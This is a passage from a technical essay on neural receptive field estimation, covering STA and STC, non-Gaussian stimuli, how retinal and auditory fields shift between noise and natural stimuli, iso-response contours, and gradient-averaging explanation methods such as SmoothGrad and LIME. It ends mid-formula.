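When a neuron responds equally to a pattern and its negative, its spike-triggered average (STA) is zero under noise that is symmetric around zero, as Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) explain in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck showed moving stripes with random contrast to H1, a motion-sensitive neuron of the fly, and found no statistically significant STA. H1 responds to the motion, which stays the same when the light and dark stripes are swapped.

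We therefore cannot tell from a flat STA alone whether the neuron is insensitive to the stimulus or has strong slopes of opposite sign.

### Spike-triggered covariance and average curvature

Squaring the stimulus before averaging removes the cancellation. Spike-triggered covariance (STC) uses the spread of the stimuli that precede spikes rather than their mean. An energy cell fires for strongly positive and strongly negative values of k₁ · x, so the stimuli that precede its spikes are more spread out along k₁ than the full set.

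Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck show what the change in spread measures by applying the Gaussian identity twice. For stimuli with mean zero,

E[x xᵀ f(x)] / E[f(x)] − C = C E[H(x)] C / E[f(x)],

where H is the Hessian of f. The left side compares the stimuli before spikes with all stimuli, and the right side contains the average curvature. For f(x) = x² and stimuli of variance 1, the stimuli before spikes have variance 3. The increase of 2 equals the second derivative, 2, divided by the mean response, 1.

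With many stimulus values, we look for the directions in which the spread has changed, which are eigenvectors of the matrix on the left. If the neuron's response depends on only K filters, at most K eigenvalues differ from zero, whatever the nonlinearity. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues simulated an energy cell with 48 stimulus values and 4,298 spikes. The STA was close to zero, but variance clearly increased along two directions, which spanned the same plane as the model's two filters. In another simulated cell, two filters reduced the response by division and appeared as directions of reduced variance. In a simulation for *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), the STA of an energy unit had a correlation of only 0.061 with the true filter, while the leading direction from STC reached 0.989.

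Curvature can also cancel. An S-shaped response function centred on the mean stimulus bends upward on one side and downward on the other, so its average second derivative is zero, but the STA still finds the filter. The two methods complement each other, though both could miss some cells.

Most analysts subtract the STA before computing the covariance. In effect, this subtracts a product of average slopes from the average curvature. For an exponential response, f(x) = exp(k · x), the two terms are equal, so STC identifies no relevant direction even though the function curves at every stimulus. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, describe this problem and the usual remedy of adding the STA to the list of relevant directions.

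With several filters, the average gradient is a weighted sum of the filters, where each weight is the average slope of the response with respect to that filter's output. These weights depend on the stimuli, so both the direction and the length of the STA can change between experiments. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck conclude that it makes sense to speak of "the" receptive field only when a single direction matters. When several matter, any set of axes for the same subspace is equally good, and a full description needs the nonlinear function over that subspace. This seems right, and it is a stronger objection to a single receptive field than neurons' thresholds, which the LN model already handles.

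### Stimuli that are not Gaussian

The results so far need different conditions. Stimuli are elliptically symmetric if stretching or squeezing the axes makes them spherically symmetric. Correlated Gaussian noise is one of many examples.

| Result | Stimuli for which it holds |
|---|---|
| The corrected STA is the best linear predictor | Any |
| The corrected STA is the average gradient | Gaussian |
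| The corrected STA points along the filter of an LN model | Elliptically symmetric |
| Standard STC finds the filters of an LN model | Gaussian |

The one-ReLU network shows the difference between the first two rows. If x is uniform between 0 and 10, the average gradient is 0.1, but the slope of the best-fitting line is only 0.028. The fitted slope is smaller because least squares gives more weight to slopes near the middle of the range than near its ends, and this function is steep only between 0 and 1.

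When the condition in the third row fails, the STA points in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a cell with filter [2, 1] fires when 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, and the stimulus is "sparse noise", in which one pixel at a time is set to 1 or −1 while the other stays at 0. Only the stimulus [1, 0] makes the cell fire, so the STA is [1, 0] and the second pixel appears to have no effect. The two pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so correcting for the covariance doesn't fix the direction. Recording for longer doesn't help either. Simoncelli and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulations with an S-shaped nonlinearity. Sparse noise pulled the STA towards one of the pixel axes, and uniformly distributed noise pulled it towards a corner of the stimulus space.

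This bias does not affect some cells. A linear cell has the same gradient everywhere, so any stimulus set that varies in all directions is enough to estimate it. A cell that applies an ordinary ReLU to k · x is also unaffected if each stimulus is as likely as its negative, because ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|, and the |z| term cancels in the average. Chichilnisky adds that black-and-white noise often works in practice. If the cell sums its input over many frames, the sums are nearly Gaussian even when the single frames are not.

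Natural images and sounds are strongly non-Gaussian, and Paninski notes that they usually lack the required symmetry. He proves that for any stimulus distribution without spherical symmetry, some nonlinearity makes the plain STA wrong even with unlimited data. The same is true of the corrected STA when the distribution lacks elliptical symmetry. According to *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, the error grows with the strength of the nonlinearity.

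Natural stimuli also make the correction unstable. Calabrese and colleagues explain that most of the variation in natural sounds lies along a few directions. Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides by the variance in each direction, so it magnifies noise in directions where the sounds hardly vary. Analysts damp those directions, but the choice of damping can bias the result.

STC was long thought to be even more fragile. Paninski and Odelia Schwartz constructed spherically symmetric stimuli for which it finds a direction at right angles to the true filter. Samengo and Gollisch found a simple correction for such stimuli. The variance changes by the same amount in every irrelevant direction, so the analyst can look for directions where the change differs from this common value instead of from zero.

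Other methods avoid the symmetry condition by searching for the filter directly. Paninski's estimator searches for the direction along which the distribution of stimuli before spikes differs most from that of all stimuli, using a measure sensitive to any difference between the two distributions. *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles* (Meyer, Diepenbrock and colleagues, 2014) trains a classifier to separate stimuli with a spike from those without, and uses its weights as the filter. These methods are better for finding k in an LN model, but they don't estimate an average gradient. The corrected STA is still the best linear predictor for the stimuli in the experiment, even when it is a poor estimate of k.

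### Effective receptive fields in convolutional networks

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the spike-triggered average (STA) and spike-triggered covariance (STC) as tools for artificial networks too. In these networks, however, an analyst can average the gradients directly instead of estimating their average.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, averaged gradients to find out how much of an image a unit in a convolutional network responds to. Each unit takes its inputs from a small window of the layer below, so a unit many layers up can depend on a large patch of the image, called its theoretical receptive field. Luo and colleagues define the effective receptive field as the part of this patch where pixels have a non-negligible effect, measured by the partial derivative of the unit's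 output with respect to each pixel. Since the derivative changes from image to image, they mostly work with its expectation over the inputs.

They found that the effective field is much smaller than the theoretical one and has a roughly Gaussian profile. This is because pixels near the centre of the field are connected to the unit by more paths than pixels near the edge. In a one-dimensional network with ten layers, windows two pixels wide and all weights equal to one, a unit at the top depends on 11 pixels. Each outermost pixel reaches it by a single path, but the middle pixel reaches it by 252, so its derivative is 252 times as large.

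For n layers with equal weights and windows k pixels wide, the standard deviation of this profile is √(n(k² − 1)/12), while the theoretical field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. A unit's effective reach therefore grows with the square root of depth, while its theoretical field grows linearly. With windows of three pixels, going from 20 to 80 layers widens the theoretical field from 41 to 161 pixels but only doubles the standard deviation, from 3.7 to 7.3. In experiments with networks of different depths, Luo and colleagues measured effective growth proportional to n^0.56, close to the prediction.

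Gradients cancel again when the weights are random, as they are before training. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the expected gradient is zero at every pixel. Luo and colleagues therefore analyse the gradient's variance, which has the same Gaussian profile. The effective receptive field thus shows how strongly each pixel affects the response, while a neuron's linear receptive field also shows whether each pixel raises or lowers the response.

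Training widens the effective field. In a network that labelled every part of a street scene, the theoretical field was 505 by 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and 150 afterwards, when it covered about 7% of the theoretical area. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on medical image reconstruction, cites this finding as a caution about the theoretical field sizes calculated for its own networks.

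Replacing a distant region entirely could still change the output even if its average derivatives are tiny, and the region could matter greatly in a few unusual images. The effective receptive field is therefore good evidence about where a unit is typically sensitive, but weaker evidence that the rest of the image can be cropped away.

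## Why linear receptive fields predict poorly for new kinds of stimuli

A linear fit can be correct and still give very poor predictions for stimuli that were rare in the experiment. Suppose x is the brightness of a spot relative to a grey background, and a cell responds with

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.6 ReLU(−x).

The cell fires when the spot gets brighter (positive x) and, less strongly, when it gets darker (negative x), with slopes of 1 and −0.6. Standard Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) covers both sides equally, so by Stein's lemma the linear receptive field is the average of the two slopes, 0.2. The full fitted line is 0.638 + 0.2x. Its positive slope makes this look like a weak "ON" cell, one that responds to increases in light. But at x = −3, the line predicts a response of 0.04, while the cell's actual response is 1.8.

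No other line fits this noise better, but even this one explains only 15% of the variance in the response. Values below −3 make up about 0.1% of the stimuli, so large errors there hardly affect the fit, but they become important when the stimuli change. If the experimenter darkens the noise so that its mean is −1, the fitted slope is −0.35 and the cell looks "OFF", even though it still computes the same function. Predictions from the original line then have a correlation of −0.72 with the cell's responses, so they tend to get the direction of change wrong.

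With a single input x, a plot of the response against x shows the V shape. A visual neuron has hundreds of inputs, so experimenters usually see only that a receptive field fitted to one kind of stimulus predicts poorly for another, and they have to work out why.

### Three causes of failure

One possible cause, as in the example, is that the neuron computes a fixed nonlinear function whose best linear fit depends on the stimulus ensemble (the distribution of stimuli in the experiment).

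The neuron may also adapt, which changes the function itself. If the example cell adapted to dark spots and its response to them fell from 0.6 to 0.3 per unit, its average slope on the original noise would rise from 0.2 to 0.35.

The estimate may also be noisy or biased. Even if the example cell responded without randomness, a slope estimated from 20 noise stimuli would have a standard error of about 0.19, nearly as large as the slope, so two such estimates could easily differ in sign. More data would reduce the standard error, but not the biases that come from non-Gaussian stimuli or from damping the covariance correction.

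These causes require different checks. To measure estimation error, an analyst can simulate a linear neuron with the same stimuli and roughly the same number of spikes as in the real recording, then estimate its receptive field separately from each stimulus ensemble. Any difference between the two estimates must come from the estimation procedure.

To detect adaptation, the experimenter can insert the same short probe stimulus into both ensembles. A fixed function gives the same response to the same input, so a different response to the probe means the function has changed. The experimenter can also switch between the two ensembles at random several times a second. If the fitted receptive fields still differ, slow adaptation cannot be the reason.

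The line between adaptation and a fixed nonlinear function depends partly on how much of the past counts as input. Suppose a cell's sensitivity depends on the average light level over the last ten seconds. Changes in sensitivity count as adaptation if the model's input covers only the last third of a second, but they are part of one fixed function if it covers the last minute. Pitkow and Meister, in *Neural Computation in Sensory Systems*, even argue that nobody would need to invoke adaptation if the true computation were known. Their example is a locust neuron that responds to two odours. When the experimenters varied both odours together instead of one at a time, the neuron's response to one of them changed sign, and calling this change "adaptation" would not explain it.

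The distinction is still useful in practice. If a cell's function is fixed over the time span of the model, a better model fitted to existing recordings could predict the response to new stimuli. If the function changes, the model also has to include whatever changes it.

### White noise and movies in the retina

The most direct recent test is *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 172 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the eye's output to the brain, from two marmoset retinas. Each retina was shown a flickering white-noise checkerboard and then natural movies with simulated eye movements.

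A separate LN model was fitted for each cell and each stimulus. Its spatial filter was the difference between two Gaussians, one for the centre of the receptive field and one for the surround, a wider region where light has the opposite effect. Each Gaussian had its own time course. The spatial filter from one stimulus was then frozen, the time courses and output nonlinearity were refitted on the other stimulus, and the model was tested on new stretches of that stimulus. This test is lenient because everything except the spatial filter can adjust to the new stimulus, so a poor result has to come from that filter.

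The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and how much it fell when the spatial filter came from the other stimulus.

| Cell type | Cells | Noise, own filter | Loss with movie filter | Movies, own filter | Loss with noise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 51 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 69 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 36 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
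| Large OFF | 16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Predictions for every cell type were worse when the filter came from the other kind of stimulus, by 0.08 to 0.20 on noise and by 0.02 to 0.08 on movies. Filters estimated from movies had stronger surrounds in all four cell types and larger centres in OFF midget cells.

Vystrčilová and colleagues warn against concluding from the small losses on movies that the filters are nearly the same. Movies have most of their energy in coarse patterns, where neighbouring points have similar brightness, while the filters differ more in how they treat fine detail. For example, with two pixels, one filter could use only the first, [1, 0], and another could add both, [1, 1]. Their outputs have a correlation of 0.71 if the pixels are independent, as in white noise, and 0.99 if the pixels have a correlation of 0.95. A badly wrong filter can therefore predict almost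 as well as the right one when the pixels are strongly correlated.

The same arithmetic may explain why movie filters predicted responses to noise so poorly. If a wrong filter loses little accuracy on movies, then movies also provide little information about which filter is right. Vystrčilová and colleagues consider this possibility but don't think it is the full explanation. They argue that surrounds are a well-established feature of ganglion cells, so the noise filters should contain them too if those filters were simply more accurate. They think the cells adapt and do not engage the surround under white noise.

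Some of their checks suggest that the stronger surrounds measured under movies are not just an estimation error. Responses to movies and noise were equally repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.77 between odd and even trials. A second model, which used 225 free pixel weights instead of Gaussian bumps, also gave stronger surrounds under movies. The movies were 25% dimmer than the noise, but dimmer light usually weakens the surround, so the difference in brightness would have had the opposite effect.

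The case for adaptation over a fixed nonlinear function is weaker. A linear surround would show up under both stimuli, but a surround with a threshold might not. The squares of the checkerboard flicker independently, so they mostly cancel over a large area, and the average of 100 squares varies only a tenth as much as a single square. Large patches of a movie get brighter or darker together and could push the surround past its threshold. In *The iso-response method*, Gollisch and Herz (2012) mention a high-threshold inhibition in the retina that may be effectively absent in white-noise experiments. A fixed circuit with this kind of inhibition would give different filters for noise and movies.

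Vystrčilová and colleagues acknowledge that a third stimulus, shared by both conditions, would have been ideal for isolating a change in the cells, and that they had no such recordings. Their results are good evidence that the best spatial filter depends on the stimulus, but they don't establish that the cells had adapted.

According to the theory of efficient coding, sensory neurons remove redundancy from their input. The theory predicts stronger surrounds for movies because a surround cancels what neighbouring points have in common. But in three of the four cell types, the measured surrounds removed almost none of this redundancy. In ON parasol cells, the filters measured with movies flattened the movies' frequency spectrum by 10% and those measured with noise flattened it by 3%, while artificial filters designed to flatten it achieved 88%. Even a good match with the theory would not have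 identified the mechanism. *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* (Zhao and Zhaoping, 2011) derives similar predictions for hearing but expressly leaves aside which linear or nonlinear mechanisms produce the changes.

There is more direct evidence that adaptation affects responses to natural images. Yu, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity*, found that ON parasol cells in macaques are surprisingly insensitive to the spatial structure of natural images. They traced this in part to adaptation in the cones, the receptors for daylight vision, which occurs before the signal reaches these ganglion cells. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, found two nonlinear mechanisms in the outer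 retina that contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli.

The size of the problem varies between studies. Vystrčilová and colleagues note that when tested on movies, models trained on noise and models trained on movies differed much more in earlier work on primate retina than in their own study. They also note that models of the visual cortex have transferred better from movies to noise than from noise to movies, the opposite of their own result.

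### Natural calls and synthetic sounds

Auditory neurons also have linear receptive fields, with weights for sound frequency and time instead of position and time. *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz, 2012) compares such fields in the auditory cortex of anaesthetized guinea pigs, using guinea-pig calls as the natural sounds and dynamic ripples as the artificial ones. Dynamic ripples are broadband sounds whose loudness pattern drifts randomly over time and frequency. The researchers matched the two sets of sounds in average power, frequency content and range of modulations.

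Of 92 recorded cells, 42 had a significant receptive field for both ripples and calls. Fields fitted to ripples predicted responses to new ripples with an average correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.08 for fields fitted to calls. For responses to calls, the correlation was 0.30 with fields fitted to calls and 0.12 with fields fitted to ripples. Predictions were modest even when the fields were fitted to the same type of stimulus, and the correlation fell by half or more when they were fitted to the other type.

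The fields also looked different. Laudanski and colleagues correlated all the weights of the two fields in each cell and found an average of 0.15, where 1 means identical shapes and 0 means unrelated ones. Each field showed excitation at the other's peak in only 13 of the 42 cells.

To find out how much of this was estimation error, they simulated 42 linear neurons with firing rates and spike timing as variable as in the real cells. Each neuron had the same field for both sets of sounds by construction, but the estimated fields had an average similarity of only 0.62. Limited data and the fitting procedure therefore distort the estimated fields considerably. They don't explain the further drop to 0.15 in the real cells, so most of the mismatch there probably has another source.

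In the simulation, prediction scores were also higher for calls (0.37) than for ripples (0.26), even though the simulated neurons processed both in the same linear way. The real neurons' higher score for calls is therefore not evidence that they process natural sounds more linearly.

Laudanski and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to nonlinear responses. They tested one candidate, rapid bursts of spikes, by deleting all the bursts and estimating the receptive fields again. The similarity fell further, to 0.10, so bursts did not explain the difference. Their data can't distinguish a fixed nonlinear function from adaptation, because each sound lasted about two seconds and they played it 20 times.

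### Two matched sets of patterns

An experiment in the primary visual cortex (V1) comes closer to isolating a fixed nonlinear function. In *Responses of V1 Neurons to Two-Dimensional Hermite Functions*, Victor, Mechler and colleagues (2005) showed cats and macaques two sets of 36 small patterns. One set looks like soft-edged gratings and checkerboards, and the other like rings and dartboards. The sets have the same contrast, size and range of spatial frequencies. Every pattern in one set is a weighted sum of patterns in the other, so a linear cell must yield the same filter with either set.

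They showed each pattern along with its negative, in which light and dark are swapped. Half the difference between the two responses gives the linear part, and half the sum gives the part that ignores the swap. For the cell at the start of this section, f(1) = 1 and f(−1) = 0.6, so the halves are 0.2 and 0.8. The cell can therefore be written as

f(x) = 0.2x + 0.8|x|.

Victor and colleagues fitted a model of the same form, except that x is the output of a filter, the two terms may have different filters, and the model includes a resting firing rate. The linear part must again be the same for both sets. A cell with one filter and a rectifier, whether one-sided like a ReLU or two-sided like the example, would pass the test.

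Of the 51 V1 cells that responded to the patterns, 37 differed between the two sets in filter shape, overall response strength or both. Filter shapes differed significantly in 28 cells, and 21 cells responded more strongly overall to one set. In one cat cell, the filter's preferred orientation differed by about 37 degrees between the sets. The statistical tests allowed for noise in the estimates.

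Slow adaptation is an unlikely explanation. Patterns from both sets appeared in random order, each for a quarter of a second followed by an equally long blank, so the cells had no time to adapt to either set. A fast mechanism that adjusts the response to contrast is also unlikely, because the two sets were matched in contrast. The best explanation is that these cells compute a function too complicated for one filter and a rectifier.

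### Curved contours

The shape of a cell's iso-response contours shows whether one filter is enough to model its responses. Each contour connects stimuli that produce equal responses, just as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height. In an LN model, f(x) = N(k · x), all stimuli with the same filter output k · x produce the same response. With two inputs, these stimuli form a straight line perpendicular to k, and with more inputs they form a plane.

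The output nonlinearity N can change the response on each line, but it can't bend the lines. A V-shaped N only puts the same response on two parallel lines. The example cell gives 0.6 both at x = 0.6 and at x = −1. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* makes the same point about units in artificial networks, where applying a ReLU or an S-shaped function to a weighted sum only changes the spacing of the contours or sets some values to zero.

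Curved contours therefore mean that the cell does something nonlinear before it has finished adding up its inputs. Suppose a cell prefers darkness, and s₁ and s₂ are the contrasts in the left and right halves of its receptive field, with negative values for dark. It responds with

f(s₁, s₂) = ReLU(−s₁)² + ReLU(−s₂)².

The contours are arcs of circles where both halves are dark. Where one half is bright, it has no effect, and the contours run parallel to its axis. Under standard Gaussian noise, the best linear predictor is about 1 − 0.8s₁ − 0.8s₂, which looks like the response of an ordinary OFF cell that sums darkness over its field.

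This predictor gives 1 for a uniform grey field (0, 0), and also 1 for a field with one very dark and one very bright half (−2, 2). The cell's real responses are 0 and 4. No output nonlinearity N can correct this error, because the filter has the same output for both stimuli, so N must give them the same response. Many ganglion cells likewise respond to spatial structure even when the total light on the receptive field does not change (Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*).

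Experimenters can trace such contours directly. In the iso-response method that Gollisch and Herz review, a computer counts the spikes after each stimulus and adjusts the next stimulus until the cell reaches a chosen response. It then searches for other combinations of inputs that give the same response. Because the response stays constant, the output nonlinearity does not affect the shape of the contour.

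For most ganglion cells in the salamander retina, this method produced contours like those of the two-half cell. The contours of a smaller group had a notch where both halves were equally dark, so an evenly dark field reached the target with unusually little contrast. Standard tests with striped patterns would have classed both groups together as "nonlinear".

The method can also locate a nonlinearity within a circuit. When the experimenters replaced the two halves with finer and finer checkerboards, the contours became nearly straight once the squares were smaller than about 100 micrometres. Bipolar cells, which pass signals from the light receptors to the ganglion cells, collect light over about that distance. They therefore seem to sum their inputs linearly, with the nonlinearity coming later.

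Recordings from locust ears show that the contour can depend on timing. When two clicks came in very quick succession, the sum of their amplitudes determined the chance of a spike, and the contours were nearly straight. When the gap was longer, though still under a millisecond, the sum of the squared amplitudes determined it, and the contours were roughly circular. In macaque V1, researchers varied the activation of the three types of cones and found flat surfaces for some cells, for which a linear field was adequate, and strongly curved surfaces for others.

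In an LN model, the gradient always lies along the filter, but when a response contour is curved, the gradient's direction changes from point to point. Pitkow and Meister conclude that an LN neuron can at best provide a local tangent to a curved response region. This seriously limits how well LN models can explain cells that recognize faces, because images of one face from different angles and in different lighting form a highly curved surface in the space of all images.

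How much this reduces prediction accuracy depends on the cells and the stimuli. Harper, Schoppe and colleagues (2016), in *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity*, fitted three models to 76 neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets, using clips of natural sound, and tested them on sound not used in the fitting. On a scale where 1 is the best score that the noise in the recordings allows, the linear field scored 0.60. Adding an output nonlinearity raised this to 0.67, and a small neural network that combined several filters reached 0.73. Here the output nonlinearity alone achieved about half of the network's improvement over the linear field. The network's advantage was modest on average but appeared in 70 of the 76 cells.

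### The most exciting image

A linear receptive field also predicts which stimulus should excite the cell most. Among images with the same overall contrast, the filter output k · x is largest for the filter itself, displayed as an image. The same is true of the response in an LN model whose output rises with k · x.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues tested this on mouse V1 in *Inception in visual cortex*, later published as *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. On the first day, they showed a mouse natural images and recorded many neurons with a microscope. They then trained a deep network to predict the responses, using three convolutional layers shared by all neurons, followed by a separate set of weights for each neuron.

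Overnight, they used the network to search for each neuron's "most exciting image", changing the pixels step by step to raise the predicted response. They did the same with a linear model. The next day they showed both kinds of image to the same neurons. The images from the deep network excited their target neurons significantly more than those from the linear model.

This is a stricter test than predicting responses to additional natural images, since the optimised images were new and were based on the model's estimate of what the cell prefers. A model that had learned only superficial regularities would probably have produced images that evoked no unusual response in the brain. Both models learned from the same recordings, so a change of stimulus between experiments can't explain why the linear one did worse.

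Two neurons with the same most exciting image can still respond differently to other images, because the most exciting image describes only the peak of the response. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* presents two such model neurons, which have different response contours. Adding noise at right angles to that image doesn't change the response of the neuron with straight contours, but it reduces the response of the neuron whose contours bend away from the origin.

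### Where linear fields work

A linear field can still describe some cells well. In the marmoset recordings, LN models predicted the responses of ON parasol cells to movies with an average correlation of 0.83. With spatial filters from white noise, the correlation was still about 0.75. That may be good enough to predict roughly when these cells will fire, but not to learn what their surrounds do.

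Results for mice are similarly mixed. Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, measured the receptive fields of several hundred ganglion cells with white noise and then showed the cells flashed natural images. LN models predicted some cells well and others badly, so an average over all cells would hide the difference. *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding* (2013) is a more favourable case. It fitted LN models of 492 mouse ganglion cells to white noise and some natural scenes together, then tested them on drifting gratings and on natural scenes left out of the fitting. Fitting to both kinds of stimuli is sensible for a model meant for broad use, but it makes the results weaker evidence on whether a receptive field measured with white noise alone would transfer to natural scenes.

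Linear fields also tend to predict well for stimuli from the ensemble used to estimate them. Zhao and Zhaoping give this as one reason researchers still use them for auditory neurons, although the fields change with the stimuli and the predictions are less reliable in the cortex. An experimenter who only needs to predict responses to more of the same noise has little reason to worry about the prediction at x = −3.

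Linear fields are best suited to sorting cells into types, because this doesn't require predicting responses to new stimuli. Every cell in a recording receives the same white noise, so differences between their fields reflect differences between the cells. Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, used responses to white noise to sort 936 macaque ganglion cells into 12 types. The receptive fields of each type formed a regular mosaic over the retina, as expected for cells of a single type, which supports the classification.

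Pitkow and Meister complain that ganglion cells with very different functions all show much the same centre and surround under white noise. The 12 types suggest that the remaining differences are enough to tell many cells apart. But Kling and colleagues still had to show the cells thousands of natural images to find out how each type responds to natural scenes.

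## Sensitivity measured around one stimulus

A receptive field measured with white noise averages the gradient of a cell's response over stimuli that have little in common with any particular scene. To learn what the cell responds to during one photograph, an experimenter can show that photograph many times, adding different faint noise each time. The average then covers only stimuli close to that photograph. Users of artificial networks also average gradients over noisy copies of one input to make a gradient map more stable.

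### The width of the cloud

Let x be the stimulus, e a vector of independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, and s the width of the cloud. Stein's lemma, applied to a cloud centred on x, gives

E[∇f(x + s e)] = E[e f(x + s e)] / s.

The left side averages gradients, so computing it requires access to the model's internals. The right side requires only the model's outputs, each multiplied by the noise pattern that produced it, then averaged and divided by s. *Derivative-free global minimization for a class of multiple minima problems* (2020) shows that both sides equal the exact gradient of fₛ(x) = E[f(x + s e)], a blurred version of f.

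The amount of smoothing depends on the cloud's width s. For example, f(x) = x³ + 0.01 sin(100x) is a cubic with a fine ripple of amplitude 0.01. At x = 0, the cubic term has slope 0 and the ripple has slope 1. The average slope over the cloud centered there is 3s² + exp(−5000s²).

| Width s | Average slope around x = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
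| 1 | 3 |

A width of 0.05 removes the ripple and leaves the cubic part almost unchanged. Smaller widths keep some of the ripple, and larger ones include the steep parts of the cubic. But 0.05 is the best width only if the ripple is unwanted. For steps of 0.001, the slope of 1 is correct.

Estimating the average from outputs gives a second reason to avoid very small widths. The output at the centre, f(x), contributes e f(x)/s to every sample. This term averages to zero, but its spread grows without limit as s shrinks. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) describes how to remove this term by subtracting f(x) from every output or by comparing outputs at x + s e and x − s e.

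Neither remedy removes noise in the outputs, such as the random variation in a neuron's spike count. The formula divides this noise by s as well, so halving the width takes about four times as many presentations for the same precision. *Highly Smoothness Zero-Order Methods for Solving Optimization Problems under PL Condition* (2023) derives an error bound in which one part grows with the width and another shrinks. For errors of size Δ in the outputs and d inputs, the best width under this bound is proportional to √(Δ/d). A noisier system therefore needs a wider cloud, which makes the result less local.

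### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, applied this averaging to image classifiers. They measured the derivatives with respect to one pixel along the line between a photograph and a second version that looked identical. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. They therefore proposed averaging the gradients computed at many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise added.

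Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by eye. They recommend a noise level of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses nearly the same settings, 5–20% noise and about 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They had no correct map to compare them with, and they acknowledge that a noisy map might faithfully describe a network that uses scattered pixels. The neater appearance is a good reason to use SmoothGrad for display, but weak evidence that its maps are more accurate.

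The cloud is also larger than the 10% figure suggests. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels with values from 0 to 1, noise of 10% moves the input a distance of about 52, compared with about 16 for the barely visible change of 8/256 per value discussed earlier. Nearly all the noisy copies lie about 52 from the photograph, so SmoothGrad averages gradients over a distant shell and includes almost none from nearby points. Along any single direction, however, the typical displacement is only 0.1. The average is therefore still fairly local for a network whose score depends on a few directions, but perhaps not for one that responds to the noise as a whole.

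Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse the choice of width by frequency in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Taking the gradient of a ripple sin(ωx) multiplies its amplitude by ω, so fine ripples dominate a plain gradient. Averaging over a Gaussian cloud of width s multiplies the amplitude by exp(−ω²s²/2), which suppresses the finest ripples. The product of the two factors is largest at ω = 1/s. Each width therefore favours ripples with frequencies near 1/s, and maps made with different widths can contradict each other.

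The width of the cloud can even change the sign of the average slope. The V-shaped cell of the previous section has a slope of 1 for bright spots and −0.6 for dark ones. Its average slope around x = −1 is −0.56 for a cloud of width 0.5 and +0.04 for a cloud of width 4, and both values are correct for their own cloud.

Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest averaging squared gradients, which cannot cancel. According to their formula, the cloud still suppresses fine ripples in this case, but this looks wrong, because the mean squared slope of the ripple 0.01 sin(100x) approaches 0.5, not zero, as the cloud widens. Squaring would keep the fluctuations that SmoothGrad is meant to remove. Their advice not to trust a single width seems sound and doesn't depend on that formula. Zhou, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, also object to users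 setting the width by hand or by rule of thumb, and propose a method that adapts it.

Wang and colleagues report a more basic objection from Seo and colleagues, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. As stated, this conflicts with the identity above, because SmoothGrad's result approaches the Gaussian-weighted average of the gradient as the number of samples grows.

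Averaging does make maps less fragile. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), a small change in the input moved the gradient from [1, 0] to [0, 1]. With a cloud of width 0.1, the two averages are [0.53, 0.47] and [0.47, 0.53]. More generally, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the average changes between two nearby inputs by at most a constant times the distance between them. That constant is proportional to the largest gradient divided by s. In this example, however, averaging also makes both features appear to matter at each point, although only the larger one affects the output there.

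### LIME and the local spike-triggered average

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains a prediction without using gradients. It creates altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and a penalty limits the fitted model's complexity. The weights of the fitted model are the explanation.

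Agarwal and colleagues study a stripped-down version for continuous features. It draws the copies from a Gaussian cloud around x, weights them equally and fits an ordinary linear regression with no penalty. They prove that with unlimited samples, this regression and SmoothGrad give the same answer:

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

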